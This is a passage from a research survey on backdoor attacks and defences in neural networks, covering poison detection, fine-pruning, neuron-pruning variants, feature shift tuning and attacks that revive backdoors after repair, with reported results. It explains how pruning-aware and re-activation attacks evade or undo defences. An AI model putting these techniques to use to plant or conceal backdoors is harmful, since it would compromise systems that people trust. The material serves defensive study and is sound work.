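where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Each brightened copy of x̃ that gets the same label as the original image x counts as +1, and each copy that gets a different label counts as −1. The image's score is the average over all copies, and a score above zero marks it as poisoned.

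The mask and the list of suspects depend on each other, so the method improves them in turn:

1. It starts with a mask that lets the whole picture through and scores every training image.
2. It treats the images with positive scores as poisoned and adjusts the mask so that the model's output for them changes as little as possible under brightening. A penalty keeps the mask small.
3. It scores all the images again with the new mask and repeats the process, four times in the published experiments.

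If the first list contains enough poisoned images, the mask should keep what they have in common, which is the trigger. Applying that mask to a clean image removes most of its content, so the model should no longer predict its original label.

The improvement comes from the mask rather than the automatic threshold, which adds little that is new. With eleven copies, a score above zero means that at least six keep the label, which is the same as an SPC above 0.5.

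On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC over eight attacks rose from 0.656 for plain SPC to 0.894. For Blended, it rose from 0.503 to 0.953. For the adaptive version of Blended, with only 0.3% of the whole set poisoned, it rose from 0.331 to 0.905. The method did badly against DFST, with an AUROC of 0.575, which Pal and colleagues acknowledge as a possible limitation. DFST changes the style of the whole picture, and a mask can't isolate a trigger that is present everywhere in a different form.

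With the automatic threshold, the method flagged 10% to 16% of the clean CIFAR-10 images when 10% of the whole set was poisoned. For BadNets, that means throwing out roughly 7,000 clean images to remove 5,000 poisoned ones. Retraining on the remaining images reduced the ASR from 100% to 0.5%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 88.4% to 81.4%. The false alarm rate was 0.6% or less on the two larger datasets.

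Some backdoors survived the clean-up. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the method caught 93.5% of the Blended poison, yet the retrained model's ASR was 89.3%. The missed images, about 0.65% of the original training set, were enough to implant the backdoor. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, ASR after retraining averaged 32.9% over three runs. The reported spread is consistent with the backdoor surviving almost intact in one run and disappearing in the other two.

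Hou and colleagues later tested this method against WaNet with modified training, and it found only 55.1% of the poison. They also searched training data with IBD-PSC, which they had designed to check inputs. It found all the poison in three attacks, including WaNet, and wrongly flagged 6.6% to 8.1% of the clean images. A defender with 100 trusted images may therefore do better with IBD-PSC than with Pal and colleagues' method, which is meant for defenders who have none.

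### Unbalanced data, sound and software agents

Most of these tests used datasets whose classes are about equal in size. *RPP* (2026) compares detectors on increasingly imbalanced data, using a ratio ρ that is 1 for balanced data and rises with imbalance. At ρ = 1, SCALE-UP caught all BadNets images and wrongly flagged 19.3% of clean ones. At ρ = 200, it caught 67.3% and wrongly flagged 54.1%, so an alarm was very weak evidence of a trigger. IBD-PSC's detection rate for BadNets also fell, from 99.4% to 51.7%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 17.8%.

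One plausible reason is that a network trained on unbalanced data tends to choose a common class when an image is unclear. A washed-out image from a common class would then keep its predicted label without any trigger. Real data are often unbalanced, so defenders may face this problem more often than an adaptive attack.

The audio equivalent of brightening an image is turning up the volume. In *STEP* (2026), SCALE-UP had an AUROC of almost exactly 0.5 against all seven audio attacks tested on one speech model. According to the paper, this is because scaling strengthens a trigger only if the system normalises all inputs by the same fixed amounts, as image classifiers usually do. A system that instead adjusts each recording to a standard loudness undoes the change in volume, so every copy keeps its label whether or not it contains a trigger.

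*IDEA* (2026) adapts SCALE-UP to AI agents that operate software through its graphical interface. The researchers used 1,000 clean steps to set a threshold that would keep false alarms to about 1%. For every model tested, that threshold was the highest score SCALE-UP can give. No step could score above it, so the detector never raised an alarm, even on steps with a trigger.

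## How fine-pruning removes a backdoor

A defender who has a model's weights can try to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger or any poisoned examples. Fine-pruning does this by deleting dormant neurons and then briefly retraining the model on clean data. Liu and colleagues first tested each stage separately and found that some backdoors survived pruning and others survived retraining.

### The three backdoored networks

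Liu and colleagues reproduced three published attacks. One targeted a face-recognition network that identified 1,283 people, and its trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses. The network identified everyone who wore the sunglasses as one chosen person, and it was 97.8% accurate on ordinary faces.

The speech network recognises spoken digits. The backdoor is meant to make it predict the next digit up when a recording contains a certain noise pattern, so that a 3 becomes a 4. This worked on 77% of recordings with the pattern, and accuracy on clean recordings was 99%.

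Their traffic-sign network has a Post-it note as its trigger. Unlike the stop-sign attack described earlier, this one has no target class, so any wrong label counts as a success. Liu and colleagues therefore calculated the attack success rate (ASR) differently for this network:

ASR = 1 − (accuracy on triggered signs / accuracy on clean signs)

The result was about 99%. Even a network without a backdoor can score above zero on this measure, because a sticker makes a sign harder to read. Gu and colleagues trained such a network, which was 90.0% accurate on clean signs and 82.0% accurate on signs with a yellow square. That gives an ASR of about 9%, so a defence could remove a backdoor completely and still leave a similar ASR.

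### Deleting the neurons that clean data leaves idle

The idea for pruning came from neurons that detected the sticker in the *BadNets* traffic-sign network. Gu and colleagues found three groups of them in the last convolutional layer, where a "neuron" is a pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the image. They also had evidence that these neurons helped cause the wrong predictions. After they retrained the network's final layers to recognise Swedish signs, these neurons still responded to the sticker. Amplifying them reduced accuracy on stickered Swedish signs from 61.6% to as little as 30.8%, while accuracy on clean signs fell less, from 74.9% to 59.4%.

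Liu and colleagues found similar neurons in their face and speech networks. They reason that a network must have spare capacity if it can learn a backdoor and still do its ordinary task well. If the backdoor occupies neurons that the ordinary task does not need, a defender can delete them with little effect on that task.

All three networks use ReLU, a function that passes on a neuron's input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. A neuron at zero adds nothing to the prediction, so deleting it makes no difference for any input that leaves it at zero. The defender proceeds as follows:

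1. Run clean images or recordings through the model and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Delete the neuron with the lowest average.
3. Measure the model's accuracy on clean data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until accuracy falls below a limit chosen in advance.

Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer, because neurons there tend to respond to fewer inputs than neurons in earlier layers, and deleting them has a larger effect. Pruning takes far less computation than training, because the defender only has to run the model.

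### A layer of ten neurons

The following numbers are invented, but they show the pattern that Liu and colleagues observed. Before pruning, the model has a clean accuracy of 98% and an ASR of 99%. Each row gives a neuron's average activation, then the model's performance after the defender deletes that neuron and all those in the rows above.

| Neuron | Activation, clean inputs | Activation, triggered inputs | Clean accuracy | ASR |
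|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 98% | 99% |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 98% | 99% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 98% | 99% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 98% | 99% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 2.1 | 98% | 85% |
| 6 | 0.02 | 1.8 | 98% | 40% |
| 7 | 0.03 | 2.6 | 97% | 1% |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 91% | 1% |
| 9 | 1.20 | 1.3 | not deleted | not deleted |
| 10 | 1.90 | 1.8 | not deleted | not deleted |

Pruning goes through three phases. Neurons 1 to 4 respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so deleting them changes nothing. Neurons 5 to 7 respond almost only to the trigger, so deleting them disables the backdoor and barely reduces clean accuracy. Neuron 8 helps classify clean inputs, so deleting it lowers accuracy. A defender who accepts a loss of up to four percentage points stops pruning here and can restore neuron 8.

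A real defender could not fill in the columns for triggered inputs or ASR, because both require the trigger. Clean accuracy is almost the same after four deletions as after seven, so it does not show when the backdoor is gone. The defender therefore has to keep pruning until accuracy suffers. If the limit on lost accuracy is too strict, pruning could stop while the backdoor still works.

Researchers still use clean performance to decide when to stop pruning. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026), which tests pruning on networks whose neurons communicate in brief spikes, stops once clean performance has dropped by four points. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tries pruning between 10% and 95% of the neurons and picks the highest share that lowers the model's clean performance by no more than 2.5%.

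### How well pruning worked on its own

In all three networks, the ASR fell sharply once Liu and colleagues had deleted between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons, depending on the network. Clean accuracy was still close to its original level at that point, so most of the layer was unnecessary for the ordinary task. This fits earlier research on pruning as a way to make networks faster.

When Liu and colleagues stopped pruning at an accuracy loss of 4%, the attack success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. Only the face network was immune to the attack, though they describe the pruned networks in general as immune. The speech backdoor still worked on some recordings, and the traffic-sign rate was well above the 9% or so that a sticker might cause without a backdoor.

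### A trainer who expects pruning

Pruning relies on the backdoor using neurons that stay idle on clean data. Liu and colleagues tested this assumption with a pruning-aware attack, in which a malicious trainer makes the same neurons produce both clean and backdoor behaviour. The other neurons in the layer stay idle and act as decoys, so the defender prunes them first, which has no effect on the backdoor.

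Normal classification and the backdoor can share a neuron because its activation varies in strength. The neuron might respond weakly to an ordinary face and strongly to one with the sunglasses, and later layers can use the difference. A trigger could also work by suppressing neurons that are normally active. In either case, the neurons' average activation on clean data looks ordinary, so ranking neurons by that average does not reveal which ones the backdoor uses.

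In the attacked face network, about 84% of the last convolutional layer was idle for both clean and triggered inputs. The idle share was about 97% in the traffic-sign network and 85% in the speech network.

Pruning then failed on all three tasks. On faces, clean accuracy fell before the ASR did, and was below 23% by the time the backdoor stopped working. On speech, the defender could reduce the ASR to 13%, but doing so lost 55% of clean accuracy, compared with 4% for the ordinary attack. On traffic signs, the ASR remained high even as accuracy fell.

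The trainer lost little by using this attack. On faces and speech, the backdoor worked about as well as before. On traffic signs, the ASR was 90% instead of 99%, and clean accuracy was 82.0% instead of 84.9%, although Liu and colleagues describe clean accuracy as unchanged.

However, only someone who runs the training, such as the outside contractor Liu and colleagues had in mind, can carry out the attack. The attacks that Qi and colleagues used against activation clustering also made clean and triggered activations more alike, but they only poisoned the data, so the attacker could not directly control which neurons the network used.

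### Why retraining alone can miss the backdoor

A defender with more computing power can fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on clean data. Fine-tuning starts from the weights the attacker supplied and changes them in small steps, which is much faster than starting again. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the version of AlexNet they used for speech within an hour, whereas training AlexNet from scratch can take more than six days.

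One might expect a model to forget a backdoor that its new training data never use. Liu and colleagues explain why this need not happen. Let a neuron receive inputs x, with weights w and bias b, so that its output is

a = max(0, w·x + b)

Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the model's error, L. For the neuron's incoming weights, the gradient is

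∂L/∂w = (∂L/∂a) · x if w·x + b > 0, and 0 otherwise

The neuron also has outgoing weights, which carry its output to the next layer. Let v be one of them and u the total input to the neuron it leads to. Its gradient is

∂L/∂v = (∂L/∂u) · a

If the neuron stays at zero on clean data, its weights do not affect clean accuracy, and the gradients for its incoming and outgoing weights are both zero. Fine-tuning therefore does not change the incoming weights, which detect the trigger, or the outgoing weights, which pass the signal on, however many clean examples the defender uses.

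This explanation fits the traffic-sign network, where fine-tuning alone reduced the ASR only from 99.1% to 92.1%, but not the face network, where fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor completely. Liu and colleagues do not discuss this result. One possible reason is that fine-tuning also changes earlier layers, which alters the signals that reach the idle neurons. Another is that some backdoor neurons are only nearly idle and still receive small updates.

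A later experiment suggests that fine-tuning can also fail because it changes the weights too little. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, fine-tuned a network with a Blended backdoor for 100 passes through 5% of the clean CIFAR-10 training data. The ASR fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%. Most weights of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer had hardly changed. The gradients were tiny for all these neurons, and those most closely linked to the backdoor did not differ significantly from the rest.

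If the backdoor neurons' inactivity on clean data were the whole explanation, their gradients should have been much smaller than those of the other neurons. Zhu and colleagues suggest instead that the network already fits the clean data so well that fine-tuning has little left to correct. Both explanations can be true, but theirs also applies to backdoors in neurons that clean data regularly activate.

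### Pruning first, then retraining

In fine-pruning, the defender prunes the model as before and then fine-tunes what remains. Against an ordinary attack, pruning should delete the backdoor neurons, and fine-tuning should restore some or all of the lost accuracy. Against the pruning-aware attack, pruning deletes only decoys. The backdoor sits in neurons that clean data activate, so those neurons receive gradients and fine-tuning can change them.

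The attacker therefore has a dilemma. A backdoor in idle neurons is exposed to pruning, and one in active neurons is exposed to fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues tested fine-tuning and fine-pruning against both attacks on all three tasks. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then the ASR.

| Task and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 97.8% / 100% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.8% / 0% |
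| Faces, pruning-aware | 97.4% / 99.8% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.7% / 0% |
| Speech, ordinary | 99.0% / 77.0% | 99.0% / 43.5% | 98.8% / 2.0% |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 98.8% / 78.0% | 98.8% / 52.0% | 98.6% / 0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 84.9% / 99.1% | 85.7% / 92.1% | 87.3% / 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, pruning-aware | 82.0% / 89.9% | 87.2% / 41.9% | 87.4% / 36.6% |

Fine-pruning reduced the attack success rate to 2% or less for faces and speech, and never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. On traffic signs, clean accuracy rose by 2.4 points for the ordinary attack and 5.4 points for the pruning-aware one.

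On faces, fine-tuning alone did as well as fine-pruning, so that result is little evidence for combining pruning with fine-tuning. The evidence for combining them comes from speech and traffic signs. It is strongest for the ordinary traffic-sign attack, where the ASR was 29% after fine-pruning and 92% after fine-tuning alone.

Liu and colleagues write that fine-tuning and fine-pruning work equally well against the pruning-aware attack, but in their speech results fine-tuning left an attack success rate of 52% and fine-pruning left 0%. Their explanation that pruning removes only decoy neurons does not account for this gap, because removing decoys should have made little difference to the fine-tuning that followed. Pruning may have continued past the decoys into neurons that carried part of the backdoor, since the defender stops only when accuracy drops.

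### What remained on the traffic signs

Fine-pruning only partly removed the traffic-sign backdoors, leaving an ASR of 29% for the ordinary attack and 37% for the pruning-aware one. Liu and colleagues point out that an attack without a target class is easier, because every mistake on a triggered sign counts as a success. Some of these mistakes would probably occur without a backdoor, since the figure for Gu and colleagues' clean network was 9%.

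The ASR formula can also be used to calculate the repaired networks' accuracy on stickered signs. For the ordinary backdoor, a clean accuracy of 87.3% and an ASR of 28.8% give an accuracy of about 62%, up from below 1% before the repair. For the pruning-aware attack, it was about 55%. These are large improvements, but a car that misreads more than a third of stickered signs would still be dangerous.

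Fine-pruning was less effective in newer tests on traffic signs. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) used three newer object detectors, which have to locate each sign as well as classify it. Some of the backdoors changed a sign's label, while others made the sign disappear from the output. When 100 clean images were used for the repair, the median ASR was 72.2% after fine-tuning, 87.0% after pruning and 74.7% after both.

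So pruning before fine-tuning gave no benefit in this test. When Dunnett and colleagues pruned more heavily, the ASR of the label-changing attacks fell below 50%, but only because the detectors were failing on clean images too. Heavier pruning raised the ASR of the attacks that made objects disappear, which is unsurprising because a damaged detector misses more objects anyway.

### Choosing a defence without knowing the attack

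The defender does not know which attack the trainer has used. Liu and colleagues treat the choice as a game in which the defender's score, or utility, is clean accuracy minus the ASR. Whatever the defender gains, the attacker loses. For fine-tuning against the ordinary speech attack, the score is

0.990 − 0.435 = 0.555

The full set of scores for speech is:

| Defence | Ordinary attack | Pruning-aware attack |
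|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.555 | 0.468 |
| Fine-pruning | 0.968 | 0.986 |

Fine-pruning scores higher against both attacks, so the defender should choose it without having to guess which attack was used. An attacker who expects this does slightly better with the ordinary attack, which limits the defender's score to 0.968.

Liu and colleagues also argue that an attacker who expects only fine-tuning should use the ordinary attack. By their own scores, this is wrong for speech, where fine-tuning scores 0.555 against the ordinary attack and 0.468 against the pruning-aware one. It is right for traffic signs, where the same calculation gives fine-tuning −0.064 against the ordinary attack and 0.453 against the pruning-aware one. Fine-pruning scores 0.585 and 0.508 on traffic signs, so it is again the better defence against both attacks. On faces, the two defences are practically tied.

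The score counts a point of clean accuracy as equal to a point of ASR, which many defenders would not accept. A company that runs a face-recognition lock might gladly give up several points of accuracy to remove a backdoor. For speech and traffic signs, fine-pruning reduced accuracy so little that a different weighting would change the conclusion only if the defender cared almost exclusively about accuracy.

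The game also includes only two attacks. Zhu and colleagues tested the defences against ten attacks on CIFAR-10, again with 5% of the clean training data. The average ASR was 95.7% without a defence, 38.8% after fine-tuning and 21.7% after fine-pruning. But fine-pruning did worse against one clean-label attack, leaving an ASR of 78.7%, compared with 10.8% after fine-tuning alone.

### Starting weights that retraining may never leave

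Liu and colleagues acknowledged that fine-pruning had limits. They tested it only on convolutional networks with ReLU, and they had no proof that it would withstand a cleverer attacker. Their main worry was that fine-tuning starts from weights the attacker chose. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce error on clean data, and it tends to settle at a nearby local minimum, a point where no small step reduces the error further. If the attacker can supply weights close to a local minimum that still contains the backdoor, fine-tuning may stop there.

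Later work found that even ordinary backdoors can have this property. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, took networks backdoored by four different attacks and fine-tuned them on all the available clean data. They then measured the ASR along the straight line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones. For all the attacks except BadNets, the backdoor still worked well at the fine-tuned weights. Moving the weights a little further in the same direction lowered the ASR considerably, with little harm to performance on clean data.

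They give a simple mathematical reason. Let d be the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights, and t the distance travelled along the line, with t = 1 at the fine-tuned weights. The backdoor loss measures the model's error in giving triggered inputs the label the attacker wants, so it is low when the backdoor works. If the original weights are at a local minimum of this loss, it rises by approximately

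(t²/2) · dᵀHd

where H describes how steeply the loss curves upwards around the starting point. The rise is small near the start, but going twice as far makes it four times as large. The approximation holds only near the original weights. The way the defender retrains probably matters as well, since fine-tuning alone reduced the ASR of WaNet, one of the four attacks, from 98.9% to 1.3% in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

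Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker who sets the weights deliberately can make a backdoor that ordinary fine-tuning cannot remove. Any neural network has a version, one layer deeper and of similar size, that gives the same output for every input, including triggered ones. Every gradient in the deeper version is zero, whatever data or measure of error the defender uses, so gradient descent never changes it.

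This does not directly defeat fine-pruning in the 2018 setting, where the customer specifies the network's design, so the contractor cannot add a layer without breaking the agreement. The theorem also applies to gradient descent, not to the pruning stage. It is more relevant to someone who downloads a finished model and accepts whatever design it has.

Liu and colleagues suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning, so that fine-tuning starts further from the attacker's weights. Enough noise would erase the backdoor, because the defender would in effect be training from scratch. But it would also erase the training the customer paid for, and Liu and colleagues left open how much noise a defender would need.

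## Backdoors that survive pruning and retraining

Fine-pruning assumes that a backdoor sits either in neurons that are inactive on clean data, which pruning removes, or in active neurons, which retraining changes. Liu and colleagues tested this on networks with a lot of spare capacity. In newer networks, backdoors often use the same neurons as ordinary recognition and can survive retraining.

### Where backdoors sit in newer networks

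*Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025) describes a detector based on the assumption about idle neurons. The detector flags a model if more than 0.1% of its neurons are dormant on clean data. Pandey and Ye tried it on two ResNet-18 image classifiers with BadNets backdoors, one for CIFAR-10 and one for German traffic signs. Both backdoors had an ASR above 99%, but the detector flagged neither model.

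Lin, Liu and colleagues, in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities*, looked for backdoor neurons by making networks forget. Unlearning is training in reverse, which changes the weights so as to increase the model's error. In one copy of a backdoored CIFAR-10 network, they unlearned clean images until accuracy was down to about 10%. In another, they unlearned triggered images until the ASR was about as low. For each neuron k in the last convolutional layer, they added up the changes in its weights:

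changeₖ = Σᵢ |θ′ₖᵢ − θₖᵢ|

Here θₖᵢ is the neuron's i-th weight before unlearning and θ′ₖᵢ is the same weight afterwards. For all four attacks examined, the neurons that changed most in one copy also tended to change most in the other. Unlearning clean images would hardly change idle neurons, so this result does not fit a backdoor made of them.

Lin and colleagues also found that neurons in backdoored networks were more "active" than those in a clean one, meaning that they had larger gradients. Their outputs were higher too. The highest average activation was 1.71 in the backdoored network and 0.57 in the clean one. The neurons that changed most during unlearning responded more strongly to triggered images, but they tended to respond fairly strongly to clean ones too.

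For a more direct test, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, deleted filters one at a time from ResNet-18 networks. Filters are the pattern detectors that Liu and colleagues counted as neurons. They measured how much each deletion increased the model's error on two tasks, classifying clean images correctly and giving triggered images the attacker's label. Some filters mattered for only one task and some for neither. Others were hybrids that contributed to both, so deleting them weakened both the backdoor and ordinary recognition.

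Backdoors still leave clear traces inside a network. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* measured how much each of 512 neurons changed its output when a trigger was added to the image. In networks with ordinary backdoors, a few neurons changed far more than any neuron in a clean network. A defender without the trigger can't make this measurement and has to find those neurons some other way. Fine-pruning looks for low activation on clean data, which appears to be a poor sign. In Lin and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the whole training set poisoned, fine-pruning left an average ASR of 54.7% across eight attacks, compared with 34.8% for fine-tuning alone.

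### Other ways to choose what to prune

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which Wu and Wang proposed in 2021, makes small changes to neurons' weights in the direction that most increases the model's error, then prunes the neurons that are most sensitive to these changes. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) tested ANP on CIFAR-10 in 19 settings, all with at most 5% of the whole training set poisoned. ANP lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from 87.8% to 7.9% and clean accuracy from 94.1% to 90.6%. It failed in one setting, a label-consistent attack that poisoned 0.5% of the whole training set, where the ASR was still 98.2%.

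In reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP), which Yige Li and others proposed in 2023, the defender first makes the model unlearn a small set of clean images. The defender then restores the model's ordinary accuracy by learning a mask, which sets how much of each neuron's output gets through. The neurons that the mask switches off are suspected of serving the backdoor, because the model can do its ordinary task without them. On Tiny ImageNet, Lin and colleagues found that RNP reduced the average ASR from 99.2% to 0.02%, but clean accuracy fell from 56.2% to 32.2%, too low for many purposes. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell much less, but the average ASR after RNP was 29.3%.

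Magnitude-based neuron pruning (MNP), by Li, Jiang and Yi, compares the size of a filter's weights with its usefulness. Training usually penalises large weights, so a filter that contributes little should have small ones. If its weights are large anyway, they may serve a backdoor. The defender learns a mask that suppresses large filters unless clean accuracy depends on them. Yang, Xu and colleagues tested MNP on CIFAR-10 in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*. It reduced the ASR of seven attacks to 4.2% or less and lowered clean accuracy by up to 4.3 points. DFST, which changes the style of the whole picture, still had an ASR of 20.2%.

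Yang and colleagues' own method, logit-margin repulsion (LMR), works on the scores from which the model picks a class. The defender first unlearns some clean images and takes the class that the model still favours as the target class, c. The next step retrains the model on clean images of the other classes with an added penalty:

max(0, z_c − z_best + m)

Here z_c is the target class's score, z_best is the highest score of any other class, and m is a margin, which Yang and colleagues set to 3. The penalty is zero only when the target class's score is at least 3 below z_best. A trigger that used to raise the target class's score just enough to make it the highest then no longer changes the prediction. Finally, the defender deletes the last-layer inputs whose weights for the target class changed most, and fine-tunes the model.

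With 1% of the CIFAR-10 test set as clean data, LMR reduced the ASR below 1% for seven attacks, including DFST, and lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 points. However, Yang and colleagues added the backdoors to networks already trained on clean data, which may have made them easier to remove. Fine-pruning also worked well on most of these networks. It reduced the ASR of Blended to 9.4%, compared with 99.3% in Lin and colleagues' test.

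Even if pruning removes the backdoor, later fine-tuning can bring part of it back. Lin and colleagues developed a defence that sets to zero the weights that changed most during unlearning, which eliminated four backdoors. Ordinary fine-tuning then raised the ASR to between 1.7% and 7.6%. When they added a penalty on large gradients, it rose to at most 2.6%. Over all eight attacks, the complete method left an average ASR of 2.2% and did not reduce average clean accuracy. It was less effective when only 1% of the whole training set was poisoned.

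### When there is too little poison for fine-tuning

Plain fine-tuning can also be less effective when less of the data is poisoned, so an attacker who can only alter data can benefit from altering less of it. Min and colleagues fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks that they had backdoored at different poison rates. Fine-tuning removed the backdoors when 10% or 20% of the whole training set was poisoned, but it mostly failed at 5% or less. At 1%, the ASR after fine-tuning was 99.8% for BadNets, 94.8% for the label-consistent attack and 82.4% for Blended.

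Their explanation is that the poison rate affects how the network represents triggered images. When 10% of the whole training set was poisoned, images with the Blended trigger formed a separate group in the activations just before the final layer. The final layer can stop assigning that group to the target class without affecting genuine examples. At 1%, the triggered images were mixed in with those of the target class, so removing the backdoor also required changing the earlier layers, and fine-tuning changed them too little. If this is right, the overlap that hides poison from activation clustering also protects the backdoor from fine-tuning.

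A high poison rate does not guarantee that fine-tuning will remove a backdoor, though. When Lin and colleagues poisoned 10% of the whole training set with the Blended attack, the attack success rate (ASR) was still 96.1% after fine-tuning.

Min and colleagues' remedy is feature shift tuning (FST), which forces the earlier layers to change. The defender replaces the final layer's weights with random ones and retrains the whole network to minimise

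L + α⟨w, w₀⟩, with ‖w‖ = ‖w₀‖

L is the error on clean data, w is the final layer's new weights, and w₀ is its original weights. The inner product ⟨w, w₀⟩ is large when the two sets of weights point in the same direction, so the penalty pushes the new weights away from the old. The constant α sets the penalty's strength. Because the final layer is different, the earlier layers have to produce different activations for the network to classify clean images.

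Across the same 19 settings on CIFAR-10, FST reduced the average ASR to 0.5% and lowered clean accuracy by one point. It made ten passes through 2% of the training data. It also reduced the ASR of Qi and colleagues' adaptive Blended attack, which activation clustering had missed entirely, from 83.0% to 1.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, it was just as effective but lowered accuracy by 5.5 points.

Amula, Samavedam and colleagues, in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*, also change the activations, but in a chosen direction. They average the clean activations of each class to get its prototype, P. A trigger moves an image of class c roughly along the line from its own prototype to that of the target class t:

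V_c = P_t − P_c

During fine-tuning, a penalty discourages movement in this direction. The defender needs some clean data and the target class, which Neural Cleanse can usually identify. Another version does not require the target class.

With 1% of the whole CIFAR-10 set poisoned, this defence reduced the ASR of six attacks to between 0.3% and 6.8%. Fine-tuning alone left four of them above 80%. Clean accuracy fell substantially for some attacks, including from 93.1% to 86.1% for Blended. On Tiny ImageNet, the ASR was still 14% to 21%, and accuracy fell by 9 to 16 points.

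Amula and colleagues also tested triggers that people can wear. In a face-recognition network with sunglasses as the trigger, fine-tuning left an ASR of 74.5%, although it had completely removed the sunglasses backdoor in Liu and colleagues' network. The prototype method reduced the ASR to 5.0%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.3% to 71.7%.

### Repairs that an attacker can undo

A repaired model may ignore the trigger and still contain much of what it learned from the poison. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin et al., 2024) tested for this by briefly retraining repaired models on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the false label. After five passes, the average ASR had risen back to about 82% in models repaired with ANP and 85% in those repaired with FST. Models that never had a backdoor kept a low ASR after the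 same retraining, so it was too brief to plant a new one.

They compared these repairs with an ideal one, in which a defender who knows the trigger retrains the model on triggered images with correct labels. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the whole training set poisoned, the average ASR was 1.3% after the ideal repair and only 2.2% after the test. A defender can therefore remove a backdoor thoroughly, at least if they know the trigger.

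The difference seems to depend on how far the repair moves the weights. Min and colleagues measured the attack success rate (ASR) along the straight line between the repaired weights and the backdoored ones, as Wei, Liu and Zha did for fine-tuning. For most repairs, the ASR rose above 20% somewhere between the halfway point and the backdoored weights. For the ideal repair, it stayed at 2% or less until more than 80% of the way to the backdoored weights.

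Min and colleagues therefore proposed path-aware minimization (PAM), which keeps pushing the weights away from the backdoor. At each step, the defender moves a short way back towards the backdoored weights W₀, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the current weights W:

W_back = W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖

The number ρ sets the length of the step back. The backdoor is stronger at W_back, so the gradient there contains more information about how to remove it. The defender does not have the real trigger, so the training data combine clean images with images that carry reconstructed triggers.

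After the retraining test, models repaired with PAM had an average ASR of 3.7% to 5.0% on CIFAR-10, depending on the network and poison rate. The average was 1.0% on CIFAR-100 and 7.5% on Tiny ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by about two points on CIFAR-10 and five on Tiny ImageNet. These ASRs are a large improvement, but the main tests covered only four data-poisoning attacks, and the method depends on reconstructing a trigger close enough to the real one.

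The retraining test assumes that the attacker can change the repaired model's weights, which Min and colleagues consider unrealistic. They also designed an attack that leaves the weights alone and adds a small, calculated change to each triggered image. It raised the ASR of repaired models by 66 points on average. The average ASR was 32.1% against repair methods that the attacker had not prepared for. Min and colleagues describe the attack as needing only queries, but the attacker prepares it with a retrained copy of the repaired model, which is much harder to get than query access.

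Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, measured how much of a backdoor remains after a repair. They picked out the neurons that respond most to the trigger and compared their activations on triggered images in different models. Let S_R be the similarity between the repaired and the backdoored model in one layer, and S_C the similarity between a clean model and the backdoored one. The backdoor existence coefficient is the average over all layers of

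(S_R − S_C) / (1 − S_C)

The backdoor existence coefficient measures how much of a backdoor remains in a model after a defence. It is 0 for a clean model and 1 for the original backdoored model. The coefficient was well above zero in defended models whose attack success rate was close to zero. It was especially high after feature shift tuning, perhaps because replacing the final layer disconnects the backdoor neurons from the label without removing them.

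The traces of a backdoor that remain after repair can be enough for a slightly altered trigger to work. Zhu, Liang and Wu tested seven attacks on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the whole training set poisoned. After FST, the original triggers succeeded 2.4% of the time on average. An attacker who could read the repaired model's weights and alter the trigger raised this to 96.5%, and one who could only query the model, up to 10,000 times per image, reached 55.3%. An attacker who built and repaired similar models, altered the trigger to work on them, and then reused it on the target model reached 70.3%. Poisoned data alone could plant several of the original backdoors, but reviving them in any of these ways takes further work and access while the model is in use.

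The CIFAR-10 figures overstate how much the old backdoor contributes, because small, calculated changes to an image can also fool clean models. With access to the weights, the same method had an average ASR of 85.0% on clean CIFAR-10 models and 93.9% on repaired ones. With queries only, the rates were 57.0% and 59.9%. The Tiny ImageNet results are better evidence because the gaps were larger. The method reached 39.8% on clean models and 71.0% on repaired ones with access to the weights, and 14.0% and 40.8% with queries only. Zhu, Liang and Wu did not test any pruning defence.

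A defender can add random noise to each query to disrupt an attacker's search for an altered trigger, but this gave little protection. For a model repaired with FST, raising the noise from its lowest to its highest level lowered the attacker's success rate from 82.2% to 58.2% but also lowered clean accuracy from 91.6% to 67.2%.

### Backdoors with no neurons that stand out

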